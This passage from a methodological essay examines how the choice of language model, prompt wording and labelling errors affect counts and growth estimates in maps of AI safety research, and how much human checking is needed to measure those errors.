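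A prompt may also mention what the labels are for, which might change how carefully a model works or how strictly it applies the rules. Labelling the same abstracts with and without a mention of safety research would test this.

### Changing the model

Two models that each get 90% of labels right can disagree on 0% to 20% of the texts, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers on a large multiple-choice exam. Even pairs of models that both scored above 60% gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions.

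Yang and Wang then examined how this affects research findings. A published trial had tested a reading programme with 5,494 schoolchildren, and trained people had graded the children's essays. Yang and Wang had eight models grade the essays using the same rubric. All eight sets of grades showed that the programme helped, but the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 using the human grades. The model whose grades correlated best with the human grades did not produce the estimate closest to the human one.

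Their second case was a study of Russian state television, which had found that news reports credit officials with good economic news. Labels from some models reproduced this finding. Labels from others suggested the opposite, that officials get the blame for bad news.

Labels still depend on the choice of model, even among more capable models. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three frontier models use the same rubric to rate how exposed various work tasks are to AI. The highest average rating was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%.

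The closest example in subject matter is *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), from the Japan AI Safety Institute. It compared the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute with nine other policy documents, using a crosswalk, which arranges two documents under the same headings. The 15 headings included safety testing, data quality and international cooperation. For each heading, a model summarised both documents, described their differences and rated their similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

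Semitsu and colleagues compared ratings from Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 Next 80B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron Nano 3 30B, using the same prompts and temperature for each. The ratings depended substantially on the model. The models disagreed a lot about methods for marking AI-generated content, and their comparisons with a Canadian research programme also varied a lot under several headings. Every model received the same passages under each heading, because ChatGPT-5.2 had extracted and sorted them in advance. The results might have differed even more if each model had also chosen the passages.

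Three AI safety researchers rated two of the document pairs by hand. Their ratings usually had a standard deviation of no more than one point, while the models' ratings differed from theirs by one to two points on average. The researchers all saw the same generated summaries and comparisons, which probably brought their ratings closer together. A six-level similarity rating is also harder to make consistently than a yes-or-no decision about an abstract, so the crosswalk is better evidence about scores, such as how central safety is to a paper, than about screening.

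### From different labels to wrong conclusions

The largest study of how these choices affect research is *Large Language Model Hacking*, by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025). They repeated 37 annotation tasks from 21 social-science datasets, including labelling text for topic, political ideology, hate speech and humour. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels, with five to seven prompts per task. The models were Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 in various sizes, plus GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

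Baumann and colleagues used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. Comparing the share of safety papers at two conferences is the same kind of test. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed no such difference where the human labels did, or showed a difference in the opposite direction.

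| Labels from | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 27% | 32% | 4% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, with equal weight given to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Random labels produced far fewer false differences than any model, because random errors affect both groups alike. A model's errors can fall more heavily on one group, and with thousands of texts even a small imbalance becomes statistically significant.

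High accuracy reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. In one task, a model and prompt with an F1 of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a difference, the estimated size of that difference was within 10% of the human estimate in only 2.7% of cases.

This also explains why a small set of human labels can do better than a huge set of model labels. With 100 randomly chosen human labels, false differences fell to around 10%, compared with 30% to 38% for model labels, whether alone or mixed with some human ones. But a small sample misses many real differences. If 5% of papers are about safety, 100 random abstracts will include about five safety papers, which is too few to compare topics.

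The study is limited as evidence about maps made in 2026. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Baumann and colleagues capped each answer at 20 tokens (words or parts of words), so the models couldn't reason in writing before choosing a label. A current model with room to reason may well make fewer errors. The reference conclusions also depend on a sharp threshold, and errors were most common where the human result was close to it. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues removed texts that the human coders disagreed on, so their data lacked some of the hardest cases.

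Yin et al. and Semitsu et al. show that newer models still disagree, but they don't update the 31% figure. It would be wrong to apply that figure to a current map.

### Why the prompt can matter little on average and a lot in one study

Baumann and colleagues also examined what predicts a wrong conclusion. Whether the prompt contained examples accounted for 0.1% of the explained variance, and whether it was detailed or brief accounted for 0.01%. Yet by choosing among the models and prompts, a researcher could produce a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. The researcher could also hide 98.1% of real differences and reverse 68.3% of them.

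The prompt may still matter despite the tiny percentages, which cover only two features of a prompt and leave out paraphrasing. Accuracy was a separate predictor, so if a better prompt made the labels more accurate, most of the benefit would count as an effect of accuracy. All the predictors together explained only about 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong.

The two findings are also compatible for a more basic reason. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 abstracts are clearly about safety, 30 are borderline and the rest are clearly about something else. Suppose also that, under each wording of the prompt, the label for each borderline abstract is effectively a coin toss. The average number of abstracts labelled as safety is then 65, and a typical wording gives a count within about three of that. Any two wordings agree on about 98.5% of the abstracts, so the wording hardly matters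 by either measure.

But a researcher who tries 20 wordings can expect the lowest count to be about 60 and the highest about 70. Reporting only the highest makes the field look about 17% larger than reporting only the lowest. If some wordings shift all the borderline abstracts in the same direction, the range could extend from 50 to 80. Nakamura and colleagues found that disagreements between models cluster on texts that people also disagree about, so something somewhat like this probably happens with real abstracts.

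The 94.4% measures how often someone searching for a desired result could find a false difference, not how often an honest researcher who picks one configuration in advance will be wrong. Even if each configuration had only a 5% chance of producing a false difference, 35 independent attempts would produce at least one 83% of the time. When Baumann and colleagues kept only the seven best models, with five prompts each (35 configurations), a false difference was still possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses.

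Averages can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. In Messing's safety ratings, wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the uncertainty, but the interaction between wording and model accounted for 12.4%. A wording that made one model stricter could make another more lenient. A mapmaker who uses only one model can't average out that model's reaction to the wording.

Researchers mapping the field should therefore write a clear codebook and try a few reasonable prompt wordings rather than search for a perfect one. They should check whether the main counts change and publish all the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests a stricter safeguard, in which researchers commit to their configuration before a new model comes out and then run the analysis on that model. In the paper's tests, six of the seven configurations that gave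 false results with an existing model no longer did so with the next eligible release.

### Error margins that leave out the configuration

Researchers often report a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in 95 of 100 similar studies. The usual calculation allows only for chance in which texts happened to be in the sample. Messing adds the other choices. Leaving out their combinations, the variance of an average is roughly

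*a*/N + *b*/V + *c*/M

where N is the number of texts, V the number of wordings and M the number of models, while *a*, *b* and *c* describe how much results vary among texts, wordings and models. The usual calculation includes only *a*/N. As the number of texts grows, that term shrinks towards zero and the interval becomes very narrow, but *b* and *c* are as large as before.

Messing had three models compare 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers, using five wordings of the prompt. With 100 comparisons, ordinary 95% confidence intervals based on one model and one wording worked reasonably well. With 2,000, they contained the average of all 15 combinations only 78% of the time. Even an interval that contains this average may miss the correct value, because all three models could share an error.

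The problem is most extreme in a map that includes every paper, such as the AI Safety Research Tracker. Its count has no sampling error, so the usual confidence interval would have zero width, even though another model or prompt wording could give a different count.

In Messing's safety ratings, the choice of model accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty, and disagreement between models about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Adding models was therefore the most cost-effective way to reduce the uncertainty. Using three models and three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by a projected 49%, at nine times the cost of a single run. Using all five wordings and repeating everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of a single run. These proportions will differ for paper abstracts, so Messing recommends a small pilot first.

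*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) traces unstable labels to five sources: a vague concept, the wording and layout of the prompt, the model's tendencies, how a program extracts the label from the answer, and how researchers combine several answers. In the paper's demonstrations, choices such as phrasing and model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Under the paper's protocol, researchers decide in advance how many prompts, repeated runs and models to use and how to combine the labels, and then report how much the labels varied.

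In the pilot for a field map, three models could each label a few hundred abstracts, including many doubtful ones, using three prompt wordings. If the nine counts are close, one model with one wording may be enough for the full collection. Otherwise, the mapmaker can publish the range or revise the codebook. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using a model where experts disagree about the concept itself, which would rule out scoring papers for relevance to existential risk.

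### When a model is retired

AI companies regularly replace their models and eventually withdraw the old ones. Someone adding a new year of papers to a map of the field may no longer have access to the model that labelled the earlier years. If a new model labels only the new papers, the change of model will look like a change in the field, even if the new model is better.

Changing the model between years can make a field appear to grow when it hasn't. Suppose a conference accepts 10,000 papers each year, and exactly 500 are about safety in both years. The model used in the first year finds 90% of the safety papers and wrongly includes 1% of the others, for a count of 545. The model used in the second year finds 95% and wrongly includes 2%, for a count of 665, so the map shows growth of 22%. The same thing can happen within a single year, as in the Claude-read database, which used Opus at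 first and then Sonnet.

The simplest solution is to relabel every year with the new model, which has become affordable. Haman found that several good models could label 50,000 short posts for a few dollars, and the Tracker contains about 56,000 papers. Abstracts are longer than posts, and a long codebook adds to the cost, but not enough to rule this out. The mapmaker should keep the old labels online so readers can see how much of the history changed with the model.

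If relabelling everything is too expensive, the mapmaker can have both models label a sample of papers from the same year before the old model becomes unavailable. The difference between their labels gives a rough correction for the total. This correction won't be accurate for small topics, and it may not hold in later years if the mix of papers changes.

A mapmaker can also use a model with downloadable weights and keep a copy, which no company can withdraw. The model's error rate can still change, because researchers invent new terms and kinds of experiments that a model trained earlier may not recognise as safety research. The model could then miss a growing share of the field, so it needs testing on recent papers too.

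The model's name is not enough to reproduce a map. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) describes a configuration by its annotation guidelines, the people who supplied the reference labels, the prompt and the model. A yearly map should include all of these, along with the exact model version, the settings and the date of each run, because a company may update a model without changing its name.

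## What do labelling errors do to growth rates and forecasts?

Even if one model labels every year's papers under the same rules, its errors can make a field seem to grow faster or slower than it does. Errors in the early years matter most because those years have so few papers. The Tracker counts 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026. Missing three papers in 2019 would change the growth rate more than missing 100 in 2026.

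### From the true share to the observed share

Suppose a conference accepts N papers, and a share p of them are truly about safety. The annotator finds a fraction Se of those p × N papers, where Se is its sensitivity. It also wrongly adds a fraction FPR (its false positive rate) of the other (1 − p) × N papers. Dividing the total by N gives q, the share of safety papers in the finished map:

q = Se × p + FPR × (1 − p)

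The right-hand side equals FPR + p × (Se − FPR), so a mapmaker who knows both rates can solve for the true share:

p = (q − FPR) / (Se − FPR)

For example, a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% turns a true share of 5% into an observed 5.45%. Subtracting 1% and dividing by 0.89 recovers the 5%.

*Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) compares this correction with one based on precision. The precision method estimates how many of the papers labelled as safety are in fact about safety, then adds an estimate for those the model missed. It is more accurate when the test papers are a random sample from the year being measured, but precision changes as a field grows. With the error rates above, precision is 48% when 1% of papers are about safety and 89% when 8% are. Someone who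 tested the model when the share was 1% and applied the results when it was 8% would estimate a share of 4%, and so report fourfold growth instead of eightfold. A larger test sample from the first year wouldn't help. The formula above avoids this problem as long as Se and FPR stay the same.

The two rates also have to be measured on papers like those in the map. If we put the rates that Roytburg and Miller measured for their safety keywords into the formula, along with the share of their collection that matched any keyword, we get an impossible true share of about −60%. This means that the papers used to measure the rates differed too much from the collection.

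### Percentage points and growth factors

Labelling errors affect the rise in percentage points differently from the growth factor, the number of times larger the share has become. If both error rates stay constant between year 1 and year 2,

q₂ − q₁ = (Se − FPR) × (p₂ − p₁)

p₂ / p₁ = (q₂ − FPR) / (q₁ − FPR)

A fairly accurate model therefore gets the rise in percentage points nearly right. The growth factor doesn't depend on sensitivity, because Se − FPR divides both shares and cancels out. A model that misses half of the safety papers every year still gives the right factor if it has no false positives. But constant false positives make a growing field's growth factor look too small, because they add the same amount to a small early share and a large later one.

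A language model can undercount a category and still roughly track its trend. *Evaluation of the Automated Labeling Method for Taxonomic Nomenclature* (2025), which sorted scientific names by their origin, compared yearly counts from a language model and from people. The model found too few names based on ecology and behaviour, but their number rose and fell much as it did in the human labels. The comparison relied partly on correlation, which would stay the same if the model added ten false names every year, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee a correct growth factor.

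### The Tracker's 25-fold rise

The Tracker's share of safety papers rose from 9 in 2,701 (0.33%) to 999 in 11,979 (8.34%), a factor of 25 over seven years. At a constant growth rate, the share doubled about every 1.5 years (7 / log₂(25)).

The Tracker's makers haven't published its error rates, so those in the table below are assumptions. In the last three rows, the assumed sensitivity is 90% in both years.

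| Assumed false positive rate | True share in 2019 | True share in 2026 | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors of either kind | 0.33% | 8.3% | 25 | 1.5 years |
| 0.1% in both years | 0.26% | 9.2% | 35 | 1.4 years |
| 0.2% in both years | 0.15% | 9.1% | 61 | 1.2 years |
| 0% in 2019, 2% in 2026 | 0.37% | 7.2% | 19 | 1.6 years |

Most people would consider a model excellent if it wrongly included only 0.2% of papers on other subjects, or one in 500. If that rate stayed constant, errors would still account for about five of the nine papers labelled as safety in 2019, and about 22 of the 999 in 2026. Removing these errors more than doubles the growth factor but shortens the doubling time by only about four months, because doubling time depends on the logarithm of the growth factor.

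The nine papers also limit how high a constant false-positive rate could have been. At 0.33%, false positives alone would be expected to produce all nine, leaving no true share from which to calculate growth. The result is less fragile when growth is measured from 2020, when the Tracker counts 26 papers. From then to 2026, the share rose 12-fold, doubling every 1.7 years.

In *On the accuracy of estimators based on a binary classifier*, Scholtus and van Delden (2020) derive a rule of thumb that labelling errors usually cause little bias in growth rates when the share and the total hardly change between two periods. The rule doesn't apply to a field whose share rose many times over.

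Their formulas do show how much the count could vary by chance. Each safety paper adds Se × (1 − Se) to the variance of the count, and each other paper adds FPR × (1 − FPR). With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the standard deviation is about 2 papers in 2019 (20% of the count) and 10 in 2026 (1%). Nearly all of the chance error in the growth factor therefore comes from the 2019 count.

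These formulas assume that the model's errors on different papers are unrelated. *The accuracy of growth rates with classification errors*, an undated summary from Statistics Netherlands, describes a method for cases where errors in different periods are related, as in quarterly turnover figures for the Dutch car trade. A conference paper appears in only one year, so an error in labelling it can't carry over to the next. But one popular phrase could cause the model to mislabel many papers, and the count would then vary more than the formulas predict.

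### When the error rates change

The last row of the table covers the possibility that safety vocabulary has spread. If more papers on other subjects now mention alignment or safety, a model may wrongly include more of them. If the false positive rate rose from 0 to 2%, 222 of the 999 papers in 2026 wouldn't belong, and the true growth factor would be 19.

Sensitivity can change too. If the model found 60% of safety papers in 2019 and 90% in 2026, perhaps because the older papers describe the same problems in less familiar words, the true growth factor would be 17. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the true growth factor would be 38. Both figures assume no false positives.

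Labelling errors are unlikely to account for most of the rise. For the true growth factor to be only 10, the model would have to mislabel 5.2% of 2026's non-safety papers as safety papers, assuming no false positives in 2019 and a constant sensitivity of 90%. About 600 of the 999 papers labelled as safety that year would then be false positives, and visitors to the Tracker's searchable list would probably notice. The data are therefore good evidence of rapid growth, but not of a particular growth factor.

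Retraining a model can also change its error rates. Scholtus and van Delden describe a program that picked out cybercrime in Dutch police reports. People had read a sample of 1,718 reports and judged 168 to be about cybercrime. The original program labelled 166 as cybercrime, close to the correct total because its 35 missed reports and 33 false ones almost cancelled out. After retraining, the program missed only 29 but wrongly added 51, for a total of 190. Switching programs between two years would therefore have shown 14% growth even if the amount of cybercrime had stayed the same.

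Scholtus and van Delden also describe a hypothetical program that misses fewer cybercrime reports than the original and adds fewer false ones. But it labels 150 reports as cybercrime, which is further from the true total than the original's count. A mapmaker who switches to a more accurate model can't assume that the count will become more accurate too.

The correction formula requires stable error rates, and Meertens and colleagues assume stability only over a short period, such as two consecutive months or quarters. A single pair of error rates probably doesn't fit the whole series from 2019 to 2026, because the typical safety paper changed over that time from a study of small networks or game-playing agents to one about chat models.

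Researchers can look for such changes by sorting the known errors by date. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of how English speakers have used the verb "consider", did this for texts from the 1820s to the 2010s. The 14 errors in one task fell in ten decades and the 12 in another fell in eight, so the study found no sign of clustering in time. With so few errors, the check could detect only a large shift, but it would be useful for a field map too.

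*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found a greater risk of distorted trends, because models assigned some labels too often and others too rarely. It checked its estimates for each decade against 2,184 human-labelled texts.

### Fourfold or 13-fold growth?

Silva reports that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), a 13-fold increase in share. These counts exclude papers that treat safety as a side note, which the second stage removed. Silva reports that the share before that stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year, and concludes that the lenient screening did not create the trend.

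That is true of the rise in percentage points, but a constant gap has a large effect on the growth factor.

| Series | 2020 | 2025 | Rise | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the second stage | 0.5% | 6.4% | 5.9 points | 13 |
| Before it, if 1.5 points higher | 2.0% | 7.9% | 5.9 points | 4.0 |
| Before it, if 2 points higher | 2.5% | 8.4% | 5.9 points | 3.4 |

Silva plots both series but doesn't give yearly counts for the earlier stage, though the published totals allow a rough check. The second stage removed 990 safety candidates, or 1.43% of all 69,290 papers, so the gap between the two series must have been below 1.5 percentage points in at least one year. If it was 1.43 points in both 2020 and 2025, the screened share still grew only about fourfold.

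A constant gap would also mean that the second stage removed about 99 of 133 candidates (three quarters) in 2020, but about 288 of 1,570 (less than a fifth) in 2025. Silva takes the closeness of the two series to mean that safety papers became more committed to safety as the field grew. But a screening model with a constant false positive rate of about 1.4% would produce the same pattern, because its false candidates would make up a smaller share of a growing total. Reading the hundred or so papers removed from 2020 would help show which explanation is right.

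The 13-fold figure is the better estimate of growth in research that treats safety as a main goal, but it could still be too low or too high. If 0.1% of other papers wrongly passed both stages every year, the true factor would be 16, and at 0.2% it would be 21. If the second stage wrongly removed ten genuine safety papers in 2020 and hardly any in 2025, the true factor would be 10. Silva's two models also agreed less on how central safety is to a paper, which the second stage judges, than on any other label.

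### Do the two maps support each other?

Yearly shares are a better way to compare the Tracker with Silva than total papers, because the two cover different conferences and years. The Tracker lists 2,328 safety papers from three conferences, including 1,008 from 2019 and 2026, which Silva doesn't cover. Silva lists 2,182 from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, so the similar totals are mostly a coincidence.

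| Share of accepted papers about safety | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, three conferences | 0.7% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| Silva, ten conferences | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |

The two maps' shares are close in every year, and both rise most sharply between 2023 and 2024. But from 2020 to 2025, the Tracker's share grew by a factor of 8.6 and Silva's by a factor of 13. Differences of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points in the first and last years are enough to cause this gap.

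The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both maps rely on DeepSeek models and nearly identical classes. Also, 59% of Silva's papers come from the Tracker's three conferences, and both maps have the same number of accepted papers from these conferences in 2020, 2022 and 2023.

The comparison shows that the trend holds when the prompt changes and a second stage is added. It can't show that DeepSeek's models recognise safety papers from 2020 as well as those from 2025, because a weakness on older papers would probably affect both maps. Silva's check with Google's Gemma model is more independent, but Silva doesn't report it by year. That check included 100 randomly chosen safety candidates, and only about four of them would have come from 2020 if the gap between Silva's two series was constant.

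ETO provides a more independent series, using its own classifier and a much broader definition. It found that the number of safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, a factor of about 4, or a doubling every 2.4 years. The Tracker's count grew from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023, a factor of 11.

ETO's slower growth doesn't show that the Tracker is wrong. ETO's broad definition includes older work on robustness and unwanted bias, which makes its early counts larger. ETO also acknowledges false positives, which would make growth look slower if their rate stayed constant. Its data end before the rapid growth of 2024. ETO's figures support the claim that safety research is growing quickly, but not a growth factor of 13 or 25.

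### Changes in which papers the map covers

Some apparent growth comes from the conferences getting larger, not from labelling errors. The Tracker's count of safety papers rose by a factor of 111, but the conferences also accepted 4.4 times as many papers, so the share of safety papers rose 25-fold. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that one of these conferences, ICLR, grew about nineteenfold between 2017 and 2025. When a conference grows that fast, a topic can gain papers every year even while its share shrinks.

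A missing conference can instead make growth look too low. Roytburg and Miller's collection has no 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML, which supplied 43% of that year's papers in Silva's collection, so their 2025 count is too low to compare with earlier years. The Tracker's 999 papers for 2026 come from two conferences, while its 744 for 2025 come from three, so the raw counts understate the latest growth.

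The absence of NeurIPS affects the Tracker's share much less. If NeurIPS accepts 6,000 papers in 2026 and 6% of them are about safety, the combined share for the year would be 7.6%, and the growth factor since 2019 would fall from 25 to 23. If 10% of them are about safety, the factor would rise to 27.

Changes in the mix of conferences can also affect the combined share of safety papers. ICLR supplied 10% of Silva's papers in 2020 and 18% in 2025. If 8% of ICLR papers and 4% of all others were about safety in both years, the combined share would still rise from 4.4% to 4.7%. This could distort a small yearly change, but it could explain very little of a 13-fold rise.

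Researchers can separate the effects of labelling and coverage by changing one at a time. To test the labels, they can relabel the same papers with another model or prompt and see how much the results change. To test coverage, they can keep the labels but include only conferences present in both years, giving each conference a fixed weight. The Tracker's website shows results separately for each conference, which makes the coverage test easier.

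### Carrying the series forward

Forecasts make these differences larger. For three rows from the earlier table, the next table shows the average yearly growth from 2019 to 2026 and a forecast that assumes the same growth rate for two more years. The error rates are again assumptions.

| Version of the series | Share in 2026 | Yearly growth | Projected share in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 8.3% | 58% | 21% |
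| Constant false positive rate of 0.2% | 9.1% | 80% | 29% |
| False positive rate rising from 0 to 2% | 7.2% | 53% | 17% |

The two corrected versions differ by less than 2 percentage points in 2026 but by more than 12 in 2028. Nearly half of the gap comes from 2019, when they differ by only about six papers.

The choice of curve affects the forecast about as much as the labels do. The published share grew by only 37% in the last year, and at that rate it would reach 16% in 2028. A straight line through the shares for 2024 and 2026 reaches 12.5% in 2028. The 58% rate can't last long, since the share would pass 100% in 2032.

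*PRISMA-LLM* (2026) uses a common method of extrapolation. From 888 papers, collected for a study of AI-assisted literature reviews and dated up to June 2025, it fitted the equation

log(N) = α + β × m

where N is the number of papers in month m. Growth per month is then e^β − 1, and adding up the fitted values for the 12 months of 2026 gives a figure for that year. The paper presents this as a summary of the recent trend and not as a calibrated forecast.

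A constant sensitivity multiplies every N by the same number, which changes α but not β, so the growth rate is right but the projected count is too low. False positives make β too small if their number stays the same each month, and too large if it grows faster than the field. An ordinary fit also gives every point equal weight, so in the Tracker's series the year with 9 papers would count as much as the year with 999.

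Growth rates for single topics are even more sensitive to labelling errors. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) used a language model to group more than 100,000 papers from over 20 AI conferences. It classified topics partly by their average yearly growth over the past two years, and concluded that the field is moving towards "safety and controllability", among other things. To calculate this growth rate, divide the latest count by the count two years earlier, take the square root and subtract 1. A topic that goes from 4 papers to 16 has grown by 100% a year. If the model missed two of the early papers, the topic really went from 6 to 16, which is 63% a year. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* proposes an early-warning sign for emerging topics, which would be most useful when a topic is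 still small and a few wrong labels matter most.

A small topic can also be misread from its share of the field. Silva's figures for agent foundations correspond to 6 papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025, so the topic stayed roughly the same size. Its share of safety research fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the rest of the field grew, but Silva writes that it "almost disappeared". Labelling three or four papers differently could turn the slight rise in the count into a fall.

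*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) fits its growth curve to staff numbers instead of papers. It estimates that technical AI safety organisations had the equivalent of 604 full-time workers in 2025, and that this number grows by 21% a year, doubling every 3.6 years. The Tracker's paper count has doubled roughly every year. Both figures can be right, since most of the Tracker's safety papers have no verified link to a safety organisation or funder.

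The staff estimates are too high for early years, and the growth rate is therefore too low, because the model behind them assumes that each organisation has always had its present number of staff. For example, it counts 30 people at Google DeepMind from 2010 on. A reader objected that the estimate of about 50 people in 2015 was too high and guessed that the number was at most 30. The author accepted the objection. With 30 people in 2015 instead of 50, average growth over the following decade would be 35% a year instead of 28%.

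A 2022 version of the same analysis predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, 20% below the later count. Some of that gap may reflect real growth, and some may reflect a change in measurement, because the new version includes more organisations. Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years had also risen between versions, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50% to 100%. A fair test of the forecast would apply the original counting rules to the new data.

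## How much human checking is enough?

Every correction in the last section needed an error rate, and the examples assumed one because hardly any mapmaker has published theirs. To measure error rates, people have to label some of the papers themselves, and how many they need depends on what the map is supposed to show. A few hundred papers are enough for a rough check on the share of safety papers in a recent year. Checking growth since 2019 or the size of a small topic requires far more.

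### A procedure for testing the labels

Content analysts had routines for managing fallible coders long before language models existed. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, recommends treating the model as one more coder in such a routine. For a map of AI safety research, it could look like this:

1. Write a codebook that defines safety research and each topic, with examples and a rule for doubtful papers.
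2. Draw about 100 abstracts at random for a pilot. Two or more people and the model label them independently.
3. Compare the labels and discuss the disagreements, which also trains the coders.
4. Revise the codebook and the prompt, and repeat the pilot on new abstracts until revisions stop improving agreement.
5. Freeze the codebook, prompt, model version and settings.
6. Draw a fresh random sample. At least two trained coders label every paper in it without seeing each other's labels or the model's. They settle their disagreements afterwards but keep the original labels on file.

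Törnberg does not treat the human labels as correct during the pilot. In a project on populism, comparing the coders' labels with a model's revealed assumptions that the coders had never written down because they shared a cultural background. Törnberg also suggests asking the model to explain its disputed labels, but warns that the explanations can be convincing enough to sway the coders. This influence is acceptable while people are still working on the codebook, but in the final test it would make the model look better than it is.

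To shorten the pilot, Nakamura and colleagues start with a random batch, then choose further texts on which several models disagree, because these are the most likely to expose an unclear rule. They also drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other.

The final test needs fresh papers. The mapmaker has revised the rules to fix errors in labeling the pilot papers, so the model will do unusually well on those. If the mapmaker changes the prompt again after a disappointing result, the next test needs another new sample.

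### Why rejected papers belong in the sample

The test sample should come from all the papers the mapmaker collected, including any that a keyword filter or model later removed. If a model labels 996 of 12,000 papers (8.3%) as safety research, reading some of the 996 would reveal false positives but none of the safety papers among the 11,004 it rejected. Roytburg and Miller's check of 120 decisions had a similar gap.

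The sample should also be random. When people pick papers by hand, they tend to choose clear cases, and a model's error rate on those is weak evidence of its error rate on ordinary abstracts. Even a random sample can't reveal papers missing from the collection, such as preprints when the collection covers only conference papers.

### How many papers to read

Suppose a mapmaker wants to show that the model's false positive rate is below 0.2%. Even at this strict target, false positives would account for about five of the Tracker's nine safety papers from 2019. If the true rate were exactly 0.2%, the chance of reading n non-safety papers without finding an error would be 0.998ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n reaches about 1,500. So a mapmaker who checks 1,500 non-safety papers and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2%. As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in n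 papers puts the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level.

A good model can easily fail this test. If its actual false positive rate is 0.1%, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of making no errors on 1,500 papers. Allowing an error or two makes the test fairer, but it requires reading more papers, and the mapmaker has to decide in advance how many errors to allow.

| Errors allowed | Non-safety papers to read | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
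|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 22% |
| 1 | 2,400 | 31% |
| 2 | 3,150 | 39% |

At this level of precision, the coders' own mistakes also matter. A random sample with 1,500 non-safety papers from this collection would include about 140 safety papers. If a coder mistakenly rejected 5% of those and the model accepted them, the model would seem to have made seven false positives. Double coding catches most slips like this, which caused nearly all the disagreements in the biology study described earlier.

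Sensitivity is harder to measure because safety papers are rare. A random sample of 500 papers might include 44 of them. If the model finds 38, its sensitivity is 86%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Halving that margin would take a random sample of about 2,000 papers, to include about 180 safety papers.

The early years need the most reading. The Tracker rejected 2,692 of the 2,701 papers from 2019. If it missed three safety papers that year, a coder would have to read about 1,700 of the rejected ones to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reading them all would be simpler and would take about 45 hours at a minute per abstract.

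### Why reading only the disagreements is not enough

To avoid reading thousands of abstracts that the model has almost certainly labelled correctly, reviewers can run a second model and read only the papers on which the two models disagree. Silva's human review worked this way.

A person who checks only the papers on which two models disagree can't measure the models' accuracy, because this misses the errors they share. Suppose two models disagree on 360 of 12,000 papers, and a person who reads those 360 agrees with the first model on 200. The first model therefore made 160 errors among them. Its error rate across all 12,000 papers is 1.3% if the models are never wrong together. But the person would find the same thing if both models were also wrong on 2% of the papers they agree on, which would add 233 errors and raise the first model's error rate to 3.3%.

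Models often make the same mistakes. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) used four automated systems to look for certain loan conditions in companies' annual reports. Having a person check only the disagreements would have left about 89% of the reports unread. A separate set of labels implied that about 5% of the reports in which all four systems found nothing did contain one of the conditions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

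Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among the more accurate models.

### Correcting the count with a random sample

A random sample can be used to correct the map's total as well as to test it. Let f be the model's label for a paper, with 1 for safety and 0 for anything else, and let Y be the human label. Over the whole collection,

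average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f)

This always holds, because the two f terms cancel. The mapmaker already knows the average of f, since the model labelled every paper. Only the average of (Y − f) is missing, and the mapmaker can estimate it from a random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this approach prediction-powered inference in their paper of the same name, and trace this simplest version to an older method from survey sampling.

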